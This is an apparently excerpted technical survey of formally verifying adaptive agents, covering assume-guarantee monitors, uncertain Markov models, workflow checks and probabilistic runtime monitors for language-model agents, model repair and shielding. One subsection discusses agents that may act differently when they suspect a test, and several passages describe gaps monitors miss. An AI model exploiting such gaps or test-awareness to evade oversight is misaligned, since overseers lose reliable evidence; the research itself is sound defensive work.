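Here the agent and the environment are both finite automata, so L\* gets an exact answer to every query. When L\* learns from a neural network, nobody can answer its equivalence queries with certainty. In *Learning to divide and conquer*, Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) prove that the procedure always terminates with the right verdict, at the latest when it reaches W. It often stops earlier, with an assumption that is good enough for the present environment, so an engineer who expects the environment to change has a reason to continue until W.

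Cobleigh and colleagues tried the method on part of the control software for K9, an experimental NASA Mars rover. The largest search covered 464 states, compared with 3,630 when checking the components together, but the whole procedure took 8.6 seconds instead of 0.5. The method would work for P1 but not for response properties such as P2.

### Monitoring the assumption

Before deployment, engineers may not know enough about the environment to establish premise 2. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) proposes proving premise 1 in advance and using a monitor to detect violations of the assumption afterwards. If the assumption is an automaton, the monitor can follow its transitions as events occur and raise an alarm when an event has no transition. Inputs usually reach a program through a software library that may change their format,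 so Sokolsky and colleagues also verify beforehand that the monitor's alarms correspond to real violations.

A monitor can't detect a breach of an assumption that takes the form of a response property, such as that every message eventually arrives.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to an aeroplane that steers itself along a taxiway. A neural network estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading from camera images, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

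Nobody can model every image the camera might take, so the researchers treated the camera and the network as the environment. They allowed the network to output any estimates, then computed the weakest assumption about those estimates under which the plane stays safe. With three positions and three headings, the model of the controller and the plane had 99 states and the assumption had seven. With 101 positions, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the computation took 82 seconds.

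The assumption allows some errors. If the plane is on the line and pointing straight ahead, the network may report that it is to the left of the line and pointing right, because the controller goes straight in both cases.

Premise 1 covers every possible network, so retraining the network doesn't affect it. The monitor enforces premise 2 by stopping the system as soon as the estimates violate the assumption. A retrained network therefore needs no new safety proof, but an inaccurate one will set off more alarms. Păsăreanu and colleagues used error rates from 11,108 images to calculate the probability of an alarm for two networks. For both, it approached 1 as the run got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate network.

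The monitor receives the network's estimates but not the plane's true position, so it has to reject some sequences that would have been harmless. It also can't detect a change in how the plane responds to steering. Such a change, for instance on ice, would invalidate the model behind premise 1. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists what an engineer must work out to derive a monitor from a verified property, including which variables the monitor can observe and how much history it must keep.

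### Probabilities within ranges

For requirements with a probability threshold, the class can be a set of probabilities. An uncertain Markov decision process gives each transition a range instead of a single value, and the checker judges a policy by its worst case within those ranges. If x(s) is the probability that a fixed policy succeeds from state s, then

x(s) = min Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′)

where the minimum is over all probabilities that lie within the ranges and sum to one.

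Take the rover that keeps trying to pick up a sample, and suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 to 0.9 and fails for good with probability 0.01 to 0.04. The worst case has the lowest chance of success and the highest chance of permanent failure, which leaves 0.16 for trying again:

x = 0.8 + 0.16x, so x = 0.8 / 0.84 ≈ 0.952

The rover therefore meets its requirement of 0.95, and no shift within these ranges calls for a new check. A shift outside them might still be harmless, because the ranges cover only a rectangle inside the region where the requirement holds. By the formula from parametric model checking, that region is exactly p ≥ 19f. This condition plays the same role as the weakest assumption does for automata.

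Ranges can also make the result too pessimistic, because they don't capture how the probabilities vary together. Suppose the rover meets only two kinds of ground. On sand p is 0.8 and f is 0.01, and on rock p is 0.9 and f is 0.04. It succeeds with probability 0.988 on sand and 0.957 on rock. The ranges also allow p to be 0.8 while f is 0.04, which happens on neither kind of ground and lowers the worst case to 0.952.

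Keeping the connections makes the problem harder. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) cites a proof that finding the memoryless policy that does best in the worse of two environments is NP-hard, even when both are fully known.

### Learning the ranges from data

Engineers can estimate each probability from observed counts and calculate a range around the estimate. Schnitzer and colleagues use the Wilson score interval, which is narrower than older alternatives. To be 99% confident that every range contains the true probability, they divide the permitted 1% chance of error equally among the unknown transitions.

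The table applies their formula to the sample-collecting rover and divides the error between p and f. In every row, 90% of attempts succeeded and 1% failed permanently.

| Attempts | Range for p | Range for f | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.778–0.960 | 0.0003–0.099 | 0.887 |
| 1,000 | 0.870–0.924 | 0.004–0.024 | 0.973 |
| 10,000 | 0.891–0.908 | 0.008–0.013 | 0.985 |

A hundred attempts are too few to show that the rover meets the 0.95 requirement, although its observed success rate is the same as in the other rows. More data narrows the ranges and raises the guarantee towards 0.989, the value calculated from the observed rates.

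The 99% means that if many rovers followed this procedure, about 99% of them or more would get ranges that contain the true probabilities. This assumes that the probabilities stayed the same while the rover collected its data. The ranges therefore reflect the rover's uncertainty about its present environment, not how much that environment may change. With 10,000 attempts, the ranges are so narrow that even a small change in the probabilities would move them outside the ranges.

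### Policies certified for unseen environments

The data has to come from several environments to cover future changes. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) samples a finite number of environments and computes a policy that is robust to all of them and meant to be robust to new ones too. This method requires each sampled environment to be known exactly. Schnitzer and colleagues removed this requirement, so the agent only needs to have acted in each one.

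One of their examples is a drone that must reach a target without hitting obstacles, in wind that varies from day to day. Each day is one environment. They sampled 600 days, then used half to train the policy and half to test it.

1. For each test environment, learn ranges from recorded flights, with a 0.01% chance of error per environment.
2. Compute the policy's worst-case probability of success within those ranges.
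3. Take the lowest result over all 300 test environments. For the drone it was 0.71.
4. Bound the risk that a new environment gives a lower value.

The last step uses the same argument as the random tests of Khmelnitsky and colleagues, with environments in place of words. Setting (1 − ε)³⁰⁰ to 1% gives a risk of ε ≈ 0.015. Schnitzer and colleagues obtain a higher bound, 0.027, because some of the learned ranges may be wrong.

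So with 99% confidence, the drone's chance of success is at least 0.71 in all but 2.7% of environments. It fell below that level in only 0.3% of 1,000 new environments. If each day's environment is a separate draw, the bound still allows about ten days a year when the chance of success is below 0.71.

Users can raise the guaranteed performance by ignoring the worst test environments, but this also raises the risk bound. The bound rises to 0.052 if they leave out five of the 300 environments, and to 0.075 if they leave out ten.

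New environments must come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. A drone certified on summer days has no guarantee in winter.

The certificate also applies to only one policy. After retraining, the engineers can test the new policy on the same 300 environments, but each test adds another 1% chance of a wrong bound, so after ten policies the chance that at least one bound is wrong may reach 10%. If they use the test results to guide the training, the argument no longer works, because the test environments have become training data.

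### How wide to make the class

A wider class lasts longer but guarantees less, as the retry example shows.

| Range for p | Range for f | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.9 | exactly 0.01 | 0.989 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.952 |
| 0.5–0.9 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.909 |
| 0.2–0.9 | 0.01–0.10 | 0.667 |

The third row covers the dust shift from the previous section, in which p fell to 0.5 and f rose to 0.05. A designer who had chosen that class in advance would not have needed to re-check anything after the shift, but could not have guaranteed 0.95 even before it. Widening the class also affects the agent's behavior if the designer chooses the policy for the worst case in the class. Schnitzer and colleagues' drone, for example, may take a long detour even on calm days, because the short route is safe only in light wind.

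One compromise is to verify several nested classes before deployment. The rover could then rely on 0.952 while its estimates stay within the narrower ranges and fall back to 0.909 otherwise. It would still need enough recent data to tell which class its environment belongs to.

No class covers events its designers left out of the model. Learned ranges normally apply only to transitions the designers listed as possible, so if nobody listed "the arm breaks", its probability is zero in every environment of the class. Even the unrestricted environment includes only combinations of inputs the program can receive. If the rescue robot has no input for a gas leak, the model checker never tries one.

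## Checking models of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose its next action and then carries that action out, usually by calling tools such as a web search, a database or an email client. The language model can write any text and may answer the same request differently each time, so nobody can list its behaviour in a transition table. Researchers instead check one of two simpler objects: the workflow, which is the ordinary code around the model that determines which step may follow which, or a statistical model of what the agent did in recorded runs.

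### The workflow as an automaton

Frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI let developers write an agent's workflow as a graph of steps. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads this graph from four such frameworks, so nobody has to model the agent by hand. Each node is a step, such as calling the language model, running a tool, waiting for a human or choosing between branches. An edge means that one step may follow another.

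The checker ignores the conditions on the graph's edges, so where the next step depends on the model's output, it follows every branch, much as Gordon's checker allows for every permitted action. Every real run then follows some path through the graph, so a rule that holds on all paths holds in all runs, whatever the model writes. However, the checker can raise false alarms about paths that no run would take. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how common these are.

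Some checks need only a simple search of the agent's graph of steps. In one example, an agent sorts incoming emails, drafts replies and sends them, but the developer has forgotten to connect the drafting step for ordinary emails to the sending step. The search finds this dead end and prints the path to it. To test whether a human always approves a sensitive action, the tool deletes every human step from the graph and searches again. If the search still reaches the action, some path skips the approval.

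To check rules about order, the tool turns each rule into a small automaton and searches the product of that automaton and the graph. The rule "Deploy → ◇ approve" resembles the response property P2 but is weaker, because the automaton reports a violation only if the agent deploys a second time before any approval. An agent that deploys once and finishes without approval passes. A stricter checker would also report any path that reaches the end of the workflow with a response still outstanding. The rule also requires approval after deployment, when most people would want it before. The rule language has no operators for the past, although the search without human steps can check for prior approval by a human.

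*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) also treats the language model as a source of arbitrary choices, inside a state machine with about 120 states. It supplies 23 templates in linear temporal logic for memory, tools, outside services and contact with humans. One requires human approval immediately before any high-risk tool call. Another forbids deceptive answers to users, but a model checker can test this only if something else has already labelled each answer deceptive or honest.

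### How much a workflow check can prove

The result of the check depends on how much the workflow restricts the language model. Many agents run in a loop where the model may call any tool after any other. The graph then contains a path for every sequence of calls, so almost any rule about order fails. For such a rule to hold, the developer has to limit which calls the model can make, for instance by making an approval step the only way to reach the payment tool.

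The checker also distinguishes tools by name, not by what they do. One of Xavier and colleagues' rules forbids the tool "drop_table", which deletes a database table. An agent without that tool satisfies the rule even if the model can send the same command through a general database tool.

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, which they wrote themselves to include typical mistakes. It found five workflows with structural faults and ten that lacked a human approval step, though some of the ten did low-risk work that may not need approval. In one workflow, it also found a missing review step that ten random runs had not exposed. Because the researchers planted the faults, the results show that the tool can find such faults, but not how often they occur in real workflows.

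The structural checks took about 0.1 seconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes. At that speed, developers can re-check the whole graph after every edit and don't need incremental methods.

Errors in reading the graph are a greater concern. In LangGraph, Agentproof identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it would mistake "manager_approval" for a model step and raise a false alarm. A model step named "rewrite_in_human_style" would presumably count as human approval, and the check could pass when it should fail.

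Fang's experiments test whether the method detects violations in recorded runs, not whether it can prove anything about all possible runs. They use an agent built on GPT-4-turbo and 15 synthetic scenarios. Checking complete recordings against the temporal rules scored 86.67%, compared with 80% for checking simple conditions before and after each action. That gap is one scenario, and Fang reports that it is not statistically significant. A version based on assume-guarantee reasoning scored 26.67%. The live monitor scored 6.67% because most violations unfolded over more steps than it tracked.

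### From recorded runs to a Markov chain

A workflow check can show that an agent might leave a stove unattended, but not how likely this is. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) estimates that probability from recordings of the agent. Its running example is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method has five steps.

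1. Choose yes-or-no statements, called predicates, that matter for the rule. Here they are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". Each combination of answers is one abstract state, so three predicates give at most eight states.
2. Record the agent's runs and translate each situation into its abstract state.
3. Count how often the runs move from each state to each other state. The proportions are the transition probabilities of a Markov chain.
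4. Add one to the count of every transition that the designers consider possible, so that a transition missing from the recordings does not get probability zero. This is Laplace smoothing.
5. Use the model checker PRISM to compute, for each state, the probability of never reaching an unsafe state.

With smoothing, the estimated probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

P(s, s′) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + k(s))

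where n(s, s′) is the number of recorded moves from s to s′, n(s) is the number of all moves out of s, and k(s) is the number of possible next states. In Wang and colleagues' example, 31 of 184 moves from the initial state led to the stove being on, or 16.8%. If four next states were possible, smoothing would change this to 32/188, or 17.0%, and give an unseen move a probability of 0.5%. In a state that the runs left only twice, the same unseen move would get 1/6. For rare states, then, the estimate comes mostly from the smoothing and hardly at all from the agent.

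The last step solves linear equations like those for the stuck rover. Suppose an agent that is cooking finishes and turns off the stove with probability 0.7, or leaves the kitchen with probability 0.3. Once away, it returns in time with probability 0.8 and stays away too long with probability 0.2. If x is the probability of staying safe, then

x(kitchen) = 0.7 + 0.3 · x(away) and x(away) = 0.8 · x(kitchen)

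This gives 0.92 in the kitchen and 0.74 outside it. While the agent works, ProbGuard looks up the value for the agent's current state and intervenes if the value is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it would intervene as soon as the agent left the kitchen. It can stop the agent or add a warning to the prompt with the rule, the current state and the risky transition.

The calculation makes sense only because tasks end. If the agent ran forever and could always reach the unsafe state from its current state, it would eventually reach it with probability 1.

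Traffic laws often set a deadline, such as stopping within ten seconds of a yellow light. For these laws, Wang and colleagues combine the chain with a countdown automaton, which starts when the trigger occurs, resets when the response arrives, and enters a violation state if time runs out. They again check whether the product reaches a bad state.

### How many recordings the estimate needs

Wang and colleagues take their sampling bound from earlier work on learning Markov chains. Suppose the estimated probability of staying safe should be within ε of the true one, with a risk of at most δ that it is not. In a slightly simplified and more cautious form, the bound requires

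n(s) ≥ (1.1 · B)² · ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

for every state s, where m is the number of states. B measures how strongly small errors in single transitions can affect the final probability. The full formula needs fewer observations where transitions are nearly certain.

With eight states, B = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the agent must leave every state at least 349 times. If it enters some state once every fifty runs, collecting that many observations takes about 17,000 runs.

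For the household tasks, B ranged from 1 to 481, and Wang and colleagues calculate that the bound requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs. For driving, B was between 10 million and 100 million because the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time. They therefore dropped smoothing for driving and settled for a guarantee about the monitored property alone, which needs 185 to 1,016 runs. The lower figure is the number of runs needed to estimate any single proportion to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

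The experiments used 30 runs per scenario or task, which the paper acknowledges is well below what certification would need. Thirty runs give a margin of error of about 0.25 on a single proportion, while the thresholds compared are only 0.2 apart.

The bound also rests on assumptions that more runs cannot repair:

- the next abstract state depends only on the present one;
- the recorded runs are independent and come from the same unchanging process that will run after deployment;
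- every transition that the designers ruled out really is impossible.

### Warnings on the road and in the household

The driving experiments used Apollo, a system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. Wang and colleagues included it to show that their monitor works regardless of how a system chooses its actions. They measured how long before each violation the monitor gave a warning in seven scenarios. They also measured how often it raised an alarm on safe drives.

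| Intervene if the probability of staying safe is below | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

At the lowest threshold, the monitor gave up to 15.84 seconds of warning without false alarms, but in three of the seven scenarios it gave less than a second. The 0.01-second warning would come too late to use, because each calculation takes about 0.1 seconds. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, doesn't show that the monitor can predict danger, because the threshold that produced it also flagged every safe drive. Wang and colleagues used the same safe drives to choose the threshold of 0.3 and to measure its false alarms, so it might produce false alarms on new drives.

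The household experiments used a language-model agent, GPT-4o-mini, in simulated tasks from a safety benchmark.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
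| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Warnings cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept task completion at 80.4% of the baseline. Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.3 resulted in about the same task completion as warnings, but twice as much unsafe behaviour.

Wang and colleagues estimated the chain from runs without warnings and did not update it during monitoring. Warnings are meant to change what the agent does next, so once one succeeds, the chain no longer describes the agent's behavior. The experiments show that warnings helped, but not that the chain's probabilities remained accurate afterwards. *AgentGuard* (2025) instead updates its model, a Markov decision process, while the agent runs.

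### Testing whether a chain fits

A program can compute transition proportions from any set of recordings, even if the agent that produced them is nothing like a Markov chain. Wang and colleagues name this as a threat to their results but report no test for it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes TraceToChain, a method that includes two such tests.

TraceToChain groups similar steps into states automatically, using features such as the type of tool and whether the step is a retry. Every run ends in success or failure. If a chain has only one intermediate state, with a probability p of success and f of failure at each step, the probability of success within d steps is

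p / (p + f) · (1 − (1 − p − f)ᵈ)

With p = 0.1 and f = 0.02, the agent's probability of success is 0.60 within 10 steps, 0.77 within 20 steps, and 0.83 eventually. If the chain fits, a developer can calculate the effect of a larger step limit without running the agent again.

One test asks whether the agent's previous state helps to predict its next one. It compares the chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

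ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the two models, which measure how well each model predicts the recordings, and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of free parameters. If ΔAIC is negative, the extra memory improves the predictions by more than the penalty for its added parameters, and the test rejects the ordinary chain. The other test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares how long successful runs take in the recordings and in the chain.

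Neither test rejected any of the 30 sets of runs from true Markov chains. On 15 sets from second-order chains, the AIC test rejected all of them and the timing test rejected none. A model can therefore pass the timing test even when its states leave out information that affects the next step.

A pass is weaker evidence than a rejection, particularly with few runs. A chain with five intermediate states has 30 free parameters, and its second-order version has 150. The ordinary chain is rejected only if the second-order version raises the log-likelihood by more than 120. A few dozen short runs may not produce a gain that large, even if the agent has a longer memory.

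The method also reports how uncertain each probability is. In one of its chains, the estimated probability of succeeding straight after a retry was 0.034, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.092. The upper end of that interval is more than twenty times the lower end.

In the main validation, the researchers generated 400 runs for each of seven synthetic agents, fitted a chain to half of the runs and compared it with the other half. The predicted probability of success by any given step was off by at most 0.053. But all of these runs were generated by Markov chains, so the result shows that TraceToChain can recover a chain when there is one. It doesn't show whether real agents behave like Markov chains.

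### What survives a new model, prompt, tool or memory

Agentproof's proof covers every output the model could produce, so it works like the checks with an unrestricted environment. The proof still holds if the model is replaced, because the new model can only choose among the same paths. An estimated chain may no longer be accurate after the replacement, because its probabilities come from the old agent's choices.

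| Change | Proof about the workflow | Estimated chain |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | still holds | estimate or test again |
| New prompt | still holds | estimate or test again |
| New tool | re-check the new graph | estimate again, perhaps with new states |
| New memory | still holds if the graph is unchanged | estimate again and check that the states still suffice |

The workflow proof has exceptions too. If a new model writes output that the code cannot interpret, the program may crash or retry in a way that the graph leaves out. A tool can also change what it does while keeping its name. If "send_email" starts copying messages to a shared folder, the graph and the verdict stay the same, but the verdict no longer guarantees what the developer thinks it does.

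Some workflow proofs do depend on the model. *Lean4Agent* (2026) describes each step by the conditions that must hold before it and those that should hold after it, and verifies that the steps fit together. The proof assumes that if a step's starting conditions hold, the model can produce a result that meets its final conditions, not that it always will. As with any assume-guarantee proof, this assumption has to be tested again when the model changes.

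A few successful runs of the new agent are not enough for the chain. If 30 runs contain no violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level. An agent with a 5% violation rate would complete 30 runs without a violation about a fifth of the time.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* offers a quick estimate for small changes, such as adding a backup tool. To a first approximation, the change in the probability of success is

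average visits to the affected state × share of moves redirected × gain in the chance of success per redirected move

Suppose the agent enters the state "tool failed" 0.5 times per run on average. The backup tool redirects 20% of the moves out of "tool failed", from a state where the agent succeeds with probability 0.3 to one where it succeeds with probability 0.7. The overall probability of success then rises by about 0.5 × 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.04. The paper recommends using this estimate to decide which changes deserve a new benchmark run. The estimate could easily be wrong for a language model, because describing a new tool in the prompt may change the model's choices in every state, not just the one where the tool is useful.

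### History that the states leave out

A language model's next action depends on everything in its prompt, which may include the whole conversation so far, and three predicates about a stove cannot represent all of that information.

Suppose an agent is in the kitchen with the stove on, and half the time the user has asked it to fetch a package. Its risk of breaking the stove rule is 18% when it has a package to fetch and 2% when it does not. The predicates do not cover packages, so the chain assigns both situations a risk of 10%. A monitor with a 15% risk threshold will never intervene, even though it should half the time. More recordings would only make the estimate of 10% more precise.

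A fourth predicate, "the agent has another errand", would fix this example. But each new predicate can double the number of states, and the sampling bound applies to every state separately. A designer must therefore choose between a coarse chain that may combine different situations in one state and a fine one that may have too few observations in each state.

Memory that lasts from one task to the next also makes runs depend on each other. An agent that stores notes may repeat a mistake because it wrote down the wrong lesson, so a hundred such runs are not a hundred independent samples. Differences between tasks can have a similar effect. If an agent always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the other half, its overall success rate is 50%. With independent attempts at that rate, five attempts at one task would all succeed about 3% of the time, but for this agent they all succeed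 50% of the time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests looking for such gaps as a sign that the runs do not come from a single chain.

### When the agent may recognise a test

Developers usually collect runs before deployment, in simulations or benchmarks. Wang and colleagues' method samples all inputs equally often unless the designer knows how often each occurs in practice. Correcting the input frequencies is fairly easy once someone has data on real use, but it is much harder to correct for an agent that behaves differently because it thinks it is being tested.

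Language models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. Such remarks do not show that the suspicion changes their behavior. If it does, it acts as another hidden predicate, and the recordings may include few runs without it. If the suspicion arises in 90% of test runs, only about 100 of 1,000 runs would show how the agent acts without it.

Neither of TraceToChain's tests would detect this problem, because the held-out runs come from the same setting as the runs used to fit the chain. Recordings from deployment would help, but a developer would learn about rare failures only after they had happened. The workflow proof is unaffected because it covers any output the model might produce, whether or not the model detects signs of a test.

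### Errors in translating requirements

All these checks need the requirement in a formal language, and developers increasingly ask a language model to write it. Dantas and colleagues' survey of 38 studies reports a benchmark of translations from ordinary English into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes what actions are available, when an agent may take them and what they change. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Such translations are usually valid PDDL, so a program will accept a wrong one and return a result that is correct for the PDDL but not for the intended problem.

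*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) uses language models to translate both an agent's plan and its specification, so an error in either translation can lead to a wrong verdict. The PDDL figures do not directly apply to this paper because it uses state models and temporal logic.

People make these errors too. In one of Fang's scenarios, an agent deletes a file and then emails a summary without human approval in between. Fang presents this as a violation of the template

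¬◇ (delete ∧ ◇ email)

The formula does not mention approval, so it forbids every email after a deletion, including one that a human has approved. The agent could therefore never complete its task.

Fang also built a program that turns English requirements into temporal logic. All its formulas were valid, but the right template was among its five best matches for only 18 of the 23 requirements (78.3%). Those requirements came from the same four categories as the templates, so requirements from other categories would probably be harder.

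Dantas and colleagues also rated the evidence for the field's nine main claims using GRADE, a scheme from medical research. Seven claims received the lowest rating, "very low", which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. The other two were rated "moderate", and none was rated "high". Most of the claims rest on one or two studies in narrow settings. For example, the 65.37% reduction in unsafe behaviour comes from a single study of one household agent.

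The researchers separately rated the risk of bias as low in six studies, moderate in 14 and high in 12, including AgentVerify. The other six contained no claim that could be rated this way. When the researchers repeated their search, they found ten earlier studies that they had missed and that all three reviewers considered eligible, including AgentGuard. The survey counts ProbGuard as the only one of its 38 studies to use a probabilistic model, but because of the missed studies, this count understates how many such methods exist.

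## What to do when re-verification fails

When a check fails after an agent has adapted, cancelling the adaptation works only if the agent's own change caused the failure. If the requirement failed because of dust on the ground, for example, the agent has no change of its own to undo.

| Response | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Undo the change | The old verdict applies again, if nothing else has changed | The agent loses the adaptation |
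| Repair the model | The repaired model satisfies the property | Someone has to make the real agent match it |
| Rebuild plans around a failed action | The new plan has the old effect, if the revised descriptions are right | The new plan needs its own check |
| Block unsafe actions (shielding) | No policy can reach an unsafe state, if the environment model is right | The agent loses some options |
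| Accept only safe improvements | The new policy is no worse than the old one, with a stated confidence | Each update needs a lot of data |

### Undoing or repairing a plan

Gordon gives her agents the first two responses. An agent can either return to its earlier plan, try a different edit and check again, or keep the edit and make other changes to the plan until the property holds.

Going back to the old plan is safe, but it doesn't remove the reason for adapting. If rover I is stuck at the lander, the old plan still requires it to return to RECEIVING, which it can't do.

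A repair can keep what the agent has learned, but it needs accurate information about what is wrong. Gordon's local test for response properties sometimes rejects harmless edits, and it gives no counterexample. An agent relying on it for a repair might try to fix a fault that doesn't exist by removing a transition it needs. Gordon therefore allows only the first option after such a check, so that with a false error the agent loses one harmless edit and the plan is not damaged. She applies the same restriction to checks that find only some of the errors, since a repair might leave the others in place.

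Researchers usually look for the smallest repair. *Abstract Model Repair* (2015) measures size by counting the states and transitions that differ, plus the states whose labels change. *Explainable Reactive Synthesis* (2020) counts relabelled states and redirected transitions, and finds a minimal repair in time at most exponential in the size of the system.

The smallest repair may just undo the edit. If the learner redirected one transition, restoring the original transition is a repair of size one, and nothing smaller can work. An engineer who wants to keep the new transition has to constrain the repair algorithm to leave it unchanged.

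A repair can also restore the properties but prevent the agent from doing its task. For example, after the lander's transition is redirected, deleting its transmit action makes P1 and P2 true again, but the lander can no longer transmit. Adding the requirement that the lander can always get back to transmitting would rule out this repair.

### Repairing a Markov chain

For probabilistic models, Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues, in *Model Repair for Probabilistic Systems*, define repair as the cheapest change of probabilities that restores the property. The engineer first marks the states whose probabilities someone can control. Each adjustable probability becomes its old value plus an adjustment, and the adjustments out of any state sum to zero. If v₁, …, vᵣ are the unknown amounts of change, the task is to minimise

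w₁v₁² + w₂v₂² + … + wᵣvᵣ²

where the weights w make some changes more expensive than others. The property must hold afterwards, and every adjusted probability must stay strictly between 0 and 1, so a repair never adds or removes a transition. Parametric model checking supplies the formula for the property.

After the dust shift, each attempt by the sample-collecting rover succeeds with probability p = 0.5 and fails for good with probability f = 0.05. The rover needs p ≥ 19f to succeed eventually with probability at least 0.95. If changes to p and f are weighted equally, the smallest repair raises p to 0.5012 and lowers f to 0.0264, so nearly all of the change is in f.

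Whether this repair is possible in practice depends on why the rover loses samples. If the gripper closes too fast, a slower grip might halve f. If the cause is sloping ground, the repaired chain describes terrain the rover isn't on. If only p can change and f stays at 0.05, p would have to be at least 0.95, which leaves no probability for a retry. The definition forbids removing the retry, so no repair exists in that case.

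The agent's own random choices are easier to change. Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues, in *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, give the example of a robot chasing an object between two places, where catching it at place 2 is dangerous. The object moves at random and can't be controlled, so only the robot's strategy has parameters to adjust. If the object starts at place 1, the robot starts at place 2 and both choose their next place with equal probability, the probability of a catch at place 2 is 1/2. Making the robot stay at place 1 with probability 0.7 lowers this to 4/9. The robot can choose place 1 with probability at most 0.9, and doing so from both places lowers the risk to 0.1, so no repair can meet a stricter limit.

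Solving the optimisation problem exactly is slow because the formula is usually complicated, so Pathak and colleagues avoid the formula. Their algorithm computes how dangerous each state is, shifts some probability away from a more dangerous successor, and repeats until the chain meets the limit or no such step remains. They prove that every step reduces the risk, though the resulting repair may not be optimal. In their experiments, which included a robot controller trained by reinforcement learning, the exact method failed even on very small systems.

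*Model Repair for Markov Decision Processes*, by Chen, Hahn and colleagues, extends the model repair problem to models with choices. *Model Repair Revamped* (2021) also allows the structure of the Markov chain to change.

If the policy is a neural network, engineers can replace it with the repaired controller, or retrain the network to imitate that controller and then check again. A repair to a chain estimated from a language-model agent's recordings is even harder to apply, because the agent has no setting that corresponds to a single transition, so developers have a target but no means of reaching it.

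### Agents programmed with beliefs and plans

Some agents, like the rescue robot that searches collapsed buildings, run an explicit program of beliefs and plans that they can edit. *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, by Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, presents a repair method for agents written in Gwendolen, a programming language for such agents. The repair starts after repeated failures in the field and does not require a failed model check.

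Their example is a robot that patrols numbered waypoints. The description of the action move(0, 1) gives a precondition, that the robot is at waypoint 0, and an expected effect, that it is then at waypoint 1.

1. After each action, the agent compares its beliefs with the expected effect and records success or failure in a log of fixed length. Once the log holds a set number of failures, say four, the agent stops trusting the description.
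2. It takes a new effect from the failures, giving more weight to recent ones. Suppose the first two failures left the robot at waypoint 3 and the next two left it at waypoint 0. With weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, the totals are 3 and 7, so the revised description is that the action changes nothing.
3. A planner searches for a sequence of actions with the old effect and puts it into every plan that used the action. If an obstacle always diverts the robot to waypoint 3, the replacement is move(0, 1) followed by move(3, 1).

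Stringer and colleagues tested this on five waypoints, with ten runs per setting. When each spare route had a 10% chance of being available, the agent found a patch in three of the ten runs. It found a patch in nine runs when the chance was 50%, and in all ten when it was 80% or more.

The patch restores the action's intended effect, provided the agent perceives its surroundings correctly. It may also cause a later action in the same plan to fail, and the new route may break a safety rule, for instance if people are working at waypoint 3.

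Gwendolen has a model checker, but it is slow. Stringer and colleagues suggest that an agent with quiet periods could use them to re-verify its patched plans, while one that needs a patch quickly may have to run it unchecked. They also consider verifying the original plans in advance against any replacement sequence up to a certain length. They expect this to produce an unwieldy number of states and to force programmers to write fail-safe plans for outcomes that can never happen.

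### Shielding

A shield does not change the policy, but it blocks any action that might make it impossible to stay safe afterwards. Suppose a rover moves along a row of five squares, and square 5 is a crater. The rover can move forward, move back or wait, but square 4 is so steep that it slides into the crater from there whatever it does. The shield therefore blocks the rover from moving forward from square 3.

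1. Start with the squares outside the crater, 1 to 4.
2. Remove every square where all actions may lead out of the set. This removes square 4.
3. Repeat until nothing changes. The rover can wait safely in square 3, so squares 1 to 3 remain.
4. In those squares, block each action that may lead out of the set. Here that is only the move forward from square 3.

The result holds for any policy, so the rover can keep learning behind the shield without a new check. The shield also allows at least one action in every remaining square, which avoids the dead ends that plain deletion can create.

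An old shield may not keep the rover safe after the environment changes. If dust makes square 3 slippery, the rover may slide from there to square 4 even when it tries to wait. A new shield would block the move from square 2 to square 3, but the old one still allows it. A monitor could detect that the first slide contradicts the model, but by then the rover is in square 4 and no action can save it.

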